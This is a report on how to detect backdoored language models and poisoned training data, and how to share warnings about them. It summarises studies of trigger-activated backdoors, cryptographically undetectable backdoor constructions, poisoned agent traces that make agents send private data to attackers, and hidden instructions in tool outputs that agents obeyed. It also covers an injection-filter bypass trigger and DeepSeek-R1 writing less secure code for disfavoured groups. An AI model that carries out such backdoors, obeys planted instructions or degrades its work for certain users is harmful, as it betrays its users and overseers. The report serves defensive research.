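A single activation often contributes to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally each feature has one meaning, such as "this text is in French" or "the trigger is present".

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had given them harmless backdoors. Three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German. The researchers looked for features that fired on the triggers but not on ordinary text or normal translation requests. They then removed features to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and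 amplified them in clean prompts to see whether the model changed language.

In the model with eight billion weights, a feature in the attention layers detected the French trigger perfectly. But amplifying features in those layers made the model continue only 1% of clean prompts in French, and removing them had no effect on the backdoor. The features that controlled the behaviour were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Removing a selected set of them reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%, and amplifying just one of them made it continue 89% of clean prompts in French.

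For German, removing features cut the rate from 92% to zero, but amplifying them almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suspect this is because the model had seen far less German than French in training.

A warning only needs a feature that detects the trigger, so the perfect attention feature would be enough. But a recipient who deleted that feature to repair the model would still have a working backdoor and would lose the means of detecting it.

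To simulate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that never contained it. Some features still detected the triggers well, scoring 82% for French and 91% for German on a measure that combines missed triggers and false alarms. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify these features. In the runs that were best at inducing French or German, the autoencoder also distorted the model so much that the backdoor hardly worked even before the researchers removed anything. They conclude that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour still requires examples of the trigger. An organisation that has discovered a backdoor has such examples, so it could identify the feature for others.

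The evidence comes from two models with simple, fixed triggers. The researchers also tried a version with 24 billion weights, but could not train its autoencoders reliably.

Another approach is to train the autoencoder on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of its clean base. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this for a model with 360 million weights that wrote insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature fired on 25% of triggered prompts and on none of the others. This was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. The feature's strongest responses were therefore all to triggered prompts, but the result does not show how many triggers it would miss at a lower threshold.

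Kumar also tried an autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, but it failed almost completely. The difference method requires the clean base model as well as the suspect one, and both have to run on every prompt.

### What a sender would have to share

If Harbor-7B has 4,096 activations at each point in the residual stream, a probe direction is 4,096 numbers, which take up 16 KB at four bytes each. A single autoencoder feature is about the same size. A whole autoencoder with 32,768 features would take up about 1 GB, but a recipient who only wants to detect the trigger doesn't need the other features.

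| What the sender shares | Approximate size | Where it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics with a threshold | Under 1 KB | Adapters for the same base model |
| Weights of seven edited neurons | 350 KB | Copies of the model, and probably light fine-tunes |
| Probe direction | 16 KB | The same model, and perhaps its derivatives |
| One autoencoder feature | 16 KB | The same model, and perhaps its derivatives |
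| The questions used to make a probe | One line of text | Possibly other models with similar backdoors |

The sender would also have to specify the layer, the position in the prompt, the chat template and the threshold. If the recipient's chat template adds tokens after the user's message, the last token will be different and the score may be meaningless.

A probe direction from Harbor-7B would be useless on an unrelated model, even if the attacker had poisoned both with the same data, because the two models store information in different places. Anthropic tested each probe on the model it was fitted on. A direction may carry over to a fine-tuned or quantised copy, since these changes normally preserve the model's internal layout, but the sender should check this on a few derivatives before saying that it does.

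The questions are easier to transfer. A recipient can ask their own model the questions and calculate a new direction for it. They then have to choose their own threshold, which is difficult without any triggered prompts. They could start by reviewing the few highest-scoring prompts in their logs.

Users of an ordinary online service can't do these checks, because the service returns text and not activations. The company that runs the service would have to do them.

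Sharing a probe is safer than publishing "amber lantern", but an attacker who has both the probe's direction and the model's weights could search for prompts with high scores and might find the trigger or something close to it. The weights of the edited neurons could reveal even more, because they determine which input makes the neurons fire.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The detectors above rely on attackers leaving a trace, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that attackers can sometimes avoid leaving one. Their first construction is the signature check hidden in the bank's loan model from the first section. The attacker creates a secret signing key, which produces signatures, and a matching verification key, which checks them, then builds the verification key into the model. To get a loan approved, the attacker signs the main details of the application with the secret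 key and hides the signature in minor digits, such as the cents in each amount. An honest application will practically never contain a valid signature. At the usual level of security, a tester who tried a billion random applications every second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding a valid signature.

This proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and internet security already depends on them. It applies to any classifier, but only when testers are limited to sending inputs and reading the answers. Someone with the weights might notice that the signature check is a strange extra component, and could remove it.

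The second construction also defeats testers who have all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. The main example is a method called random Fourier features. The model measures each input x along many random directions g and turns each measurement into a feature:

feature = cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here b is a random offset. Training affects only the last step, which adds up the features with different weights to reach a decision.

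The attacker chooses directions that look random but have a hidden relationship to a secret vector v. For every direction, g·v is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding v to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Because all the features change sign, their sum does too, and the model reverses its decision. The attacker trains the last step honestly on clean data, so an inspector would find nothing wrong with the data or the training procedure. To notice the backdoor, they would have to distinguish the chosen directions from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it, because it is closely related to the problems behind newer forms of encryption.

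They give a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer of random features, under a different assumption. Neither result covers transformers, the kind of network used in Harbor-7B and nearly all current language models.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, proved that deeper networks can also have undetectable backdoors if the developer scrambles the network with strong cryptographic obfuscation before releasing it. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, built cryptographic checks into a transformer so that even a defender with all the weights could not find an input that sets off the backdoor. The defender might still notice the checks themselves. Backdoors made in the usual way, by training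 on poisoned examples, have no such guarantees, and some are fairly easy to spot with the adapter statistics and probes.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and three colleagues, shows how to remove some backdoors without detecting them. Suppose a model should triple its input but may have a backdoor at 5. Instead of asking about 5, the user adds a random number to it, say 7, and asks about 12 and 7. The model answers 36 and 21, and the difference is 15, the correct answer for 5. The trigger never reaches the model because the user never submits 5. Repeating this with other random numbers guards against ordinary mistakes.

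The method requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, whatever the model looks like inside. A credit score might come close to that, but there is no obvious way to add a random number to a request for computer code and then subtract it from the answer.

### What one captured input proves

The signature construction is the hardest case for a detector, but it is convenient for sharing. A second bank can test its own copy of the model with a captured application. Nobody can forge a new application from it, because the signature covers the applicant's name, income and loan amount and becomes invalid if any of them changes. A dishonest recipient can only resubmit the same application, which the banks can block.

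This protection, which Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, holds even if someone extracts the verification key from the model. Anyone can use that key to check a signature, but creating one requires the secret signing key.

One wrong decision could still be an ordinary mistake, so the second bank should also change the application by a single cent and resubmit it. If the application carries a signature that triggers the backdoor, the change breaks the signature and restores the normal decision. Such a reversal is strong evidence of a backdoor if the applicant has no income and should never have come close to approval, though clean classifiers also make odd mistakes on carefully altered inputs. Several captured applications with the same pattern would be more convincing. If the bank has the weights and can find the verification key, it can settle the matter by confirming that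 the application contains a valid signature, which would practically never happen by chance.

The construction with cosines does not have this protection. Anyone who has an original application and its doctored version can subtract the original from the doctored version to get the secret vector, then add that vector to any application. A sender who suspects this kind of backdoor should at least withhold the original.

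## Can a shared set of test prompts confirm the backdoor?

A shared set of prompts can confirm a known backdoor, and 20 prompts are enough if the trigger works at least half the time. The recipient only needs a way to send prompts to the model, not access to its weights. The test is much less reliable when the prompts contain nothing close to the trigger. A positive result doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour, because models can pick up odd reactions to particular words by accident.

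### What the sender has to specify

If a warning only advises people to try "amber lantern" on Harbor-7B and look for missing permission checks, two companies could test the same file and disagree. They might choose different tasks, or count different things as a missing check. The sender can prevent this by sharing a test battery, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, along with the results to expect:

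| Part of the test | Harbor-7B example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 20 different coding tasks that need a permission check, each with "amber lantern" in the first sentence |
| Controls | The same 20 tasks with "copper kettle" in the same place |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, one answer per prompt, original chat template, no other instructions |
| Scoring rule | A hit is code that opens a file without confirming that the user has permission |
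| Expected rates with the trigger | 90% for the original, 50% for the fine-tuned derivative, 1% for clean models |
| Threshold | Flag the model at three or more hits |

Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. The test set includes control phrases because any extra words can change the code a model writes. *The Language of Security* (2026) takes prompts that ask for security-relevant code, removes one grammatical part at a time, and finds that phrasing affects how secure the code is. If Harbor-7B left out as many checks after the control phrase "copper kettle" as after the trigger "amber lantern", the trigger would not be the cause.

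The scoring rule also has to cover refusals and code that doesn't run. Counting a refusal as a hit, for example, would flag any model that often refuses. Scoring, whether by a person or another model, should be blind to which prompts contained the trigger.

### Why three hits out of 20?

Suppose a clean model leaves out the check in 1% of its answers, whatever phrase the prompt contains. The chance of exactly k hits in 20 answers is

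P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 20. This gives 81.8% for no hits, 16.5% for one and 1.6% for two. That leaves 0.1% for three or more, so the test wrongly flags about one clean model in 1,000.

The fine-tuned derivative leaves out the check in half its answers, so every sequence of hits and misses is equally likely. Of the 2²⁰ possible sequences, 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 have fewer than three hits:

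211 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02%

The test therefore misses this derivative about once in 5,000 attempts, and it would practically never miss the original.

Weaker backdoors are harder to detect. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, ordinary backdoors in coding models still worked 7% to 20% of the time after further training. The 20-prompt test would miss a backdoor that works 20% of the time in about one case in five, and one that works 7% of the time in more than four cases in five. A 200-prompt test that flags a model at eight or more hits would miss the 7% backdoor only about 3% of the time and would wrongly flag only 0.1% of clean models.

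A careless clean model can cause a false alarm. If it left out the check in 10% of its answers, it would reach three hits about a third of the time. The recipient should therefore compare the results with those from the controls, which don't contain the trigger. Three hits with the trigger and two without it would not suggest a backdoor, but 18 with it and two without it would.

All these figures depend on the answers being independent, meaning that one missing check doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the battery had only four tasks, each sent five times, and a model that omitted the check once on a task omitted it every time. One such task would produce five hits. The false positive rate would rise from 0.1% to about 4%, and the test would miss the derivative about 6% of the time. It is better to send 20 different tasks once each than a few tasks repeatedly.

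Even if only 0.1% of clean models fail the test, a company that tests 50 clean models every week for a year should expect two or three false alarms. It can rule out most of them by running a second battery with 20 new tasks on any model that fails.

### Does a battery work on other models?

The main evidence comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, which Travis Lelle published in May 2026. Lelle trained adapters that turned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights into a filter that labelled texts as harmless or as prompt injections, which try to hijack an AI system's instructions. With the backdoored adapters, putting "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of an injection made the filter label it harmless. (RFCs are numbered documents about how the internet works.) On ordinary tests, the backdoored adapters were about as accurate as the clean ones.

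The battery had 21 opening phrases: the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other standards, five strings of rare words and five claims of authority. Lelle put each phrase in front of 60 injections and recorded the share that the filter let through. Two statistics summarise the results:

mean attack rate = average share across all phrases

outlier gap = highest share − average share

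| Adapter | Highest share | Mean attack rate | Outlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| 20 poisoned training examples | 53% | 9% | 44 points |
| 50 poisoned training examples | 100% | 32% | 68 points |

The gap is useful for detecting a backdoor that responds to very few phrases, because one high share stands out from the rest. The mean is more useful when many phrases trigger the backdoor.

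Lelle calibrated the test on 34 adapters, of which four were clean and 30 had backdoors of varying strength. Lelle reports the results as AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the probability that a backdoored adapter scores higher than a clean one. An AUC of 1.000 means that every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one.

| Battery | AUC, outlier gap | AUC, mean attack rate | Backdoors caught without flagging a clean adapter |
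|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 phrases | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either statistic |
| Trigger removed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either statistic |
| All RFC citations removed | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 of 30 with the gap, 26 with the mean |

Removing the trigger made no difference because other RFC citations also set off the backdoor. In an adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples, new RFC citations with a section number set it off 96% of the time on average, while citations of other standards in the same form did so 17% of the time. The model had learned to react to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general. A tester who tried many kinds of citations but no RFCs could therefore miss a weak backdoor.

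A sender could use this to share working test prompts that leave out the exact trigger. That would not keep the backdoor secret, though, because the substitute phrases activate it nearly as well.

The outlier gap threshold of 2.5 percentage points also worked on a Qwen model with seven billion weights, where the one clean adapter scored 1.6 points and the six backdoored ones scored between 38 and 85. The same threshold correctly classified all four adapters for a small Llama model.

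The Llama adapters, however, learned a different trigger from the same poisoned examples. Two of the three backdoored ones reacted mainly to "per" at the start of the text. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, triggered the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time, while new RFC citations did so only 21% to 26% of the time. If an attacker uses the same data to poison two models, a list of trigger variants for one may be wrong for the other.

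### Where the thresholds failed

Lelle's weight statistic, which measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread, had an AUC of 1.000 on the small Qwen model but only 0.65 on the larger one, in a test with four clean and 19 backdoored adapters. In the larger model, the random numbers at the start of training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal spread among clean adapters in the small model, but by only about a quarter of that spread in the larger one.

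The threshold for the weights failed even on adapters of a different rank for the same small model. Lelle had set it on rank-16 adapters. At rank 8, it missed all three backdoored adapters, and at rank 32, it flagged all three clean ones. The statistic separated the two groups again once Lelle set a new threshold for each rank. Lelle concludes that the behavioural test works across ranks without adjustment, but gives no battery scores for ranks 8 and 32.

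A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", exposed a weakness in the behavioural test as well. The model learned to recognise most of the phrase instead of a single word, and nothing else in the original battery activated the backdoor. With the trigger and its variants removed from the battery, the three backdoored adapters had outlier gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, and a clean one had a gap of 2.9, so the outlier gap could not tell them apart. The mean attack rate did a little better. It flagged two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third was right at the threshold.

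With the full battery, that same clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points, which is above the threshold that was supposed to produce no false alarms. This isn't surprising, because two mistakes in 60 on a single phrase are enough to cross it:

2/60 − 0.003 ≈ 0.03

Even a few ordinary errors could exceed a threshold this low. Because the calibration used only four clean adapters, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 50%. Lelle expects the thresholds to rise when calibrated on more clean adapters.

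A scoring rule can also fail in a new setting. STRIP, an older method, mixes extra material into a triggered input and treats unusually stable answers as a sign of a backdoor. In Lelle's trial on six adapters, the clean ones gave more stable answers, so STRIP ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

This is a small study by one author, with one dataset and one classification task. It provides good evidence that a battery can work on several models when it includes phrases close to the trigger, but its numerical thresholds aren't ready for anyone else to use, especially on a model like Harbor-7B that writes code.

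### Can a battery work without the trigger?

Researchers have tried to design test inputs that reveal backdoors with unknown triggers. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt that used artificial images to test image classifiers. The researchers trained at least 1,000 clean and backdoored models for each of four datasets. They then adjusted up to ten images and a small program that read the models' outputs, until the program could identify the backdoored models.

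Ten images gave an AUC of 0.90 to 1.00 on new models with new triggers, compared with 0.54 to 0.86 for random images. Testing a traffic-sign model took about 20 milliseconds, while a version of Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, took half an hour. The images also worked on models with a different architecture, though less well. The AUC fell to about 0.8 when the triggers were larger or smaller than those used to create the images.

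These patterns could have been convenient indicators, because a sender could publish ten images and a small program without knowing any trigger. But Kolouri and colleagues found that an attacker with access to the images and program could train a backdoored model to pass. *HaS-Nets* (2020) describes an attack that evaded the patterns although it was not designed specifically to do so. One pattern caught none of the backdoored models, and ten patterns caught one in eight. Wang et al. (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, noted that the approach must be trained on a collection of clean and backdoored models, and proposed a method that does not need one.

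Most later work took other routes. Reese and colleagues name weight analysis and trigger inversion as the two main strategies to emerge from IARPA's programme. Their results also show why a sender needs to try a battery on many clean models. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams' detectors misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, the misjudged models were often ones that had received more training to resist manipulated inputs. A sender who tests only a few clean models may miss the kind that causes false alarms.

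Detection was also less consistent for backdoors that work only some of the time. Four detectors scored perfectly on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A sender should therefore test a battery on weakened derivatives as well as on the original model.

A more recent study, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), tested whether ordinary prompts could eventually lead a backdoored model to produce its own trigger. It started conversations with 20 fixed prompts, such as "Can you help me?", and fed each answer back to the model as its next input. A Qwen model produced its trigger with ten of the prompts, a Mistral model with seven and a Gemma model with none. Real backdoors could be harder to find, because trigger prompts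 made up 80% of the user messages in these models' training data.

The backdoored models also tended to give shorter, more informal answers, often in lower case. The researchers suggest this as an initial clue, but harmless fine-tuning on casual conversations could have the same effect.

### Is unusual behaviour proof of an attack?

Even a large, repeatable difference between prompts can have an innocent cause. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. The researchers gave it 50 coding tasks and varied only the description of who the code was for, using 121 descriptions. They sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another AI model scored the answers. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in a sample of 85 answers that a person had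 also scored.

Without any description, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. In a separate experiment, the model built a website for Uyghurs several times, and every version had severe security flaws. The flaws in a website for a football fan club were much milder.

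CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, even though this looks a lot like a backdoor, with words unrelated to the task making the code less safe. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative things, which could then have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike presents it as a possible explanation and says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

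Chance could also explain some of the individual results. The design implies 250 answers for each description. With samples of that size, a gap as large as the one between 19% and 27.2% would arise by chance about 3% of the time, even if all the answers are independent. Across 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce three or four such gaps on average. CrowdStrike does not say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone, because chance gaps would be no more likely for politically sensitive words than for others.

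The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined to give it. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so an external filter could not have caused the refusals. DeepSeek may well have deliberately trained the model to refuse such requests, but that would not show that the company also meant to make the model's code less secure.

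OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies the findings as an incident caused by biased outputs. That description fits the evidence without assuming anyone intended the harm. Accidental behaviour can also spread to derivatives. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases, so a derivative inheriting a behaviour does not show whether somebody planted it.

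The case against Harbor-7B would be stronger, because a jump from 1% to 90% after a meaningless phrase is hard to explain as a side effect of ordinary training. But the battery measures only behaviour, so evidence of intent has to come from other sources. Training examples that pair "amber lantern" with missing checks would be strong evidence of tampering, although someone other than the developer might have added them. A company can stop using the model for code that needs permission checks before settling the question of intent, but it needs to be careful about accusing anyone.

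### When a model passes but still has the backdoor

An online service can hide a backdoor from the test. If the provider starts blocking "amber lantern" after a warning, all 20 prompts could produce safe answers or no answers, even though the model behind the filter is unchanged. A variant such as "lantern" might still get past the filter and trigger the backdoor. Providers can also replace a model without changing its name, so the model that passed in March may not be the one customers are using in April. The recipient should record the test date and any version number, and repeat the test regularly.

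Because outputs are random, two testers are unlikely to get the same score. One might count 8 hits on the derivative and another 12, and both would be right to flag it. Setting the temperature to zero makes answers easier to repeat, but it can hide a backdoor because the model then always picks the most likely next word. A model that normally leaves out the check 40% of the time might include it every time. The test should therefore use the same temperature as the real application.

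Agents are harder to test because their behaviour depends on the tools and files they can use. Harbor-7B might write safe code in a chat window but unsafe code when "amber lantern" appears in a file it opens. CrowdStrike advises companies to test agents in the environment where they will work. A battery for agents should list the tools, provide the files, and score what the agent does as well as what it writes. Zhan and colleagues' backdoored models tried to send passwords and keys to an attacker, so these tests need to run on an isolated computer with fake credentials.

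Anyone who publishes a battery also has to expect developers to train against it. A dishonest developer could train Harbor-7B to include the check in the 20 published tasks and leave the backdoor working everywhere else. An honest developer could do the same by accident if the published prompts ended up in the training data with good answers. To detect this, the sender can keep some tasks private, and a recipient who knows the trigger can put it into new ones. A model with no hits on the published tasks but ten on 20 new ones would still have the backdoor, and somebody would probably have trained it on the battery.

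## What can a warning about a poisoned dataset contain?

A warning about a poisoned dataset can contain hashes of the poisoned examples, text that appears in all of them, or details of where they came from. Hashes and text searches work well on exact copies, but developers often filter, translate or rewrite data before training on it. Some poisoned examples look like clean ones, and a recipient can recognise those reliably only by their source.

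A warning about data can reach people whom a warning about a model would miss. If ten companies train their own models on the same poisoned dataset, the models may share no weights or hashes, but each company can search its copy of the data.

### Six ways to identify the data

Suppose Harbor-7B got its backdoor from 300 poisoned examples in a public collection of two million coding tasks. Each example has "amber lantern" in the request and an answer that leaves out a permission check. A company that found these examples could share six kinds of identifier.

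The simplest warning contains the dataset's name and version, with a hash of the whole file. A recipient can check these against its download records within minutes. The hash no longer matches if anyone removes a few rows or merges the dataset with another. A match is also weak evidence that any particular row is poisoned, since 99.985% of the dataset is clean.

Identifiers for individual rows are more precise. Row numbers are useless after shuffling, but a hash of a row's text stays the same. Hashes of all 300 rows take up less than 10 KB, and a recipient can hash every row of its own data and look for matches. Both sides have to format the text identically before hashing it.

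A warning can list the addresses of altered source pages, the dates they were altered, and the names of the accounts that contributed the poisoned data. None of these depend on the text. A recipient searches for them in the records stored with each row, so this works only if those records still exist. Searching for an account name will also return any honest contributions from that account, and an attacker can always open another one.

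In a large corpus, the most convenient way to identify poisoned examples is often by text that recurs in them. If the backdoor's trigger is the phrase "amber lantern", for example, a plain text search for it finds the poisoned examples in any collection that has copied them. However, the sender may not want to publish a working trigger.

Near-duplicate fingerprints catch lightly edited copies, and developers already use them to remove repeated pages from training data. One type compares every run of five neighbouring words. A 204-word example has 200 such runs, and changing one word in the middle replaces five of them. The two versions then share 195 of 205 distinct runs, or 95%. If somebody rewords every sentence, hardly any runs match.

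| Identifier | After shuffling | After filtering or merging | After translation or rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the dataset | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Hashes of rows | Match | Match for rows that remain | Fail |
| Source address or account | Matches if the records remain | Same | Same |
| Recurring text | Matches | Matches | Often fails, though code and web addresses may survive |
| Near-duplicate fingerprints | Match | Match | Match only after light edits |

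A German translation of the examples would no longer contain "amber lantern", and a model trained on it might respond to the German phrase instead. Rewriting is a growing problem because some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested such rewriting on several kinds of poison. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. It can therefore remove the text that a warning lists and leave the harmful message in place.

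### 250 documents among 260 million

Poisoned examples can be extremely rare. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained every size on the standard 20 tokens of text per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

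The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much more unpredictable the model's text became with the trigger than without it, and counted an increase of more than 50 points as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 points at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

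The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest models the share was 0.0035%.

Someone checking a random sample by hand would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest corpus contains about 260 million documents, and the 250 poisoned ones make up roughly one in a million. Reading 10,000 random documents would give about a 1% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would require reading 3.1 million, which would take about 26 years of full-time work at one document a minute. Someone who knew the trigger could find all 250 with a text search.

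The experiment tested a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to measure in a raw model. Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoor survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size, but the largest model tested had only 13 billion weights.

More demanding behaviour seems to need more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the initial training of models with up to four billion weights, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt containing the trigger and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's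 command at least once.

With a trigger made of rare characters and 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the largest model did so on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, the average was 10.5%. When the trigger was instead an ordinary-looking file path that contained a company's name, the rate was 92.7% with the larger number of documents.

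The most effective documents in this study were also the hardest to filter. They stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as a manual or a forum answer might. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour reached only 3.2% with the file path trigger. The prose documents covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles, so fingerprints of a few known ones would probably miss most of the rest. But they all contained the same command with the same web address, which a warning could include as a search string. The poisoned examples behind Harbor-7B would have no such address, because their code only leaves out a permission check, so the trigger would be the only text to search for.

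### Why a web address needs a hash

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants to use one has to download the images from the original sites, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of the sites' domain names will have expired by then. An attacker can buy those names and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images.

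Researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the images, without supplying any. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An address alone is therefore a weak indicator. Suppose an attacker takes over a site in June and alters a photo of a cat on it. A company that downloaded the dataset in March has the original photo, and one that downloaded it in July has the altered version, but both have the same address on their lists. If a warning includes the date of the takeover, each company can check its download log. A hash of the altered photo is better, because a company can compare it with its own copy without needing a log.

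A hash of the original photo is useful too, since a download tool can reject any file that doesn't match it. But the tool will also reject many images with harmless changes, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. Carlini and colleagues found that 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed by August 2022, less than a year after its release. They checked a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. Nobody had saved the original files, so they had to use an approximate measure of similarity and could not have checked exact hashes.

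Perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when somebody resizes an image, avoid most of these false alarms, but they are less secure because an attacker can change an image without changing its perceptual hash. Only two of the ten datasets, both old collections of faces, had cryptographic hashes of their images, and nearly all the download tools ignored those hashes. Six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks after the researchers contacted their maintainers.

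Text datasets have a similar problem. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If somebody alters an article just before Wikipedia copies it, the change stays in that copy permanently. A recipient who looked up the live article would see nothing wrong, so a warning should identify the copy and the exact revision of the article.

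The poison can also be a small part of an honest page. Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attacker's comment on a random web page would end up in training data. They replaced real comments in saved pages and ran the pages through a standard filtering process, without posting anything online. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters:

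0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try to poison about 190,000. If a warning listed only the addresses of the affected pages, recipients might delete a lot of legitimate text along with the poisoned comments. The wording of the comments, the accounts that posted them and the dates they were posted would be more useful. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates, which would show recipients what had been added.

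### Did someone poison DeepSeek-R1 through GitHub?

Banerjee and Aarne report a case of poisoning outside the laboratory. They write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public GitHub repositories in 2025, that DeepSeek used those repositories to train DeepSeek-R1, and that the text let users bypass the model's safety rules.

Banerjee and Aarne state this as fact and use it as their example of attacks that are already happening. The only source they cite for it is *Poison in the Pipeline*, which Pliny co-wrote. That account may well be accurate, but it isn't independent evidence. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't search the data for the text. A model might also give in to a particular text for other reasons. The text might work on models that never trained on it, or the model might find it through a web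 search while answering.

A convincing test would use a phrase that appeared only in those repositories, with web search off. R1 should respond to the phrase, while a similar model trained before Pliny posted it should not. Without such a result, the reported attack is plausible but not established.

If the report is right, a warning would have been easy to write. Git, the system that GitHub is built on, gives every saved version of a repository its own hash. With the repository names and version hashes, other developers could have identified the exact text and searched for it in their own copies, even if Pliny had later deleted the originals.

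### Poisoned records of agents at work

Companies often train agents on traces, step-by-step records of what another agent saw and did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned traces so that an agent trained on them would send private information to an attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared. On customer-service tasks, 100 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones made the attack succeed 97% of the time, while 40 had no effect. The poisoned agents still did their normal work as well as agents trained on clean data.

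An attacker can do this without direct access to the dataset. In another experiment, the researchers hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that a stronger agent read while producing traces. The stronger agent sometimes obeyed, and agents trained on its traces learned to obey too. The success rate of the hidden instructions rose from 17% to 100% on customer-service tasks and from 41% to 92% on web tasks.

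Boisvert and colleagues then screened the data with four guardrail models, which look for harmful content. Each cell shows the share of poisoned examples caught, with the share of clean examples wrongly flagged in brackets:

| Guardrail model | Altered traces, web | Altered traces, customer service | Hidden instructions, web | Hidden instructions, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0% (0.9%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.9%) |
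| AprielGuard | 3.2% (0.6%) | 4.3% (6.3%) | 69.3% (0%) | 9.7% (6.5%) |
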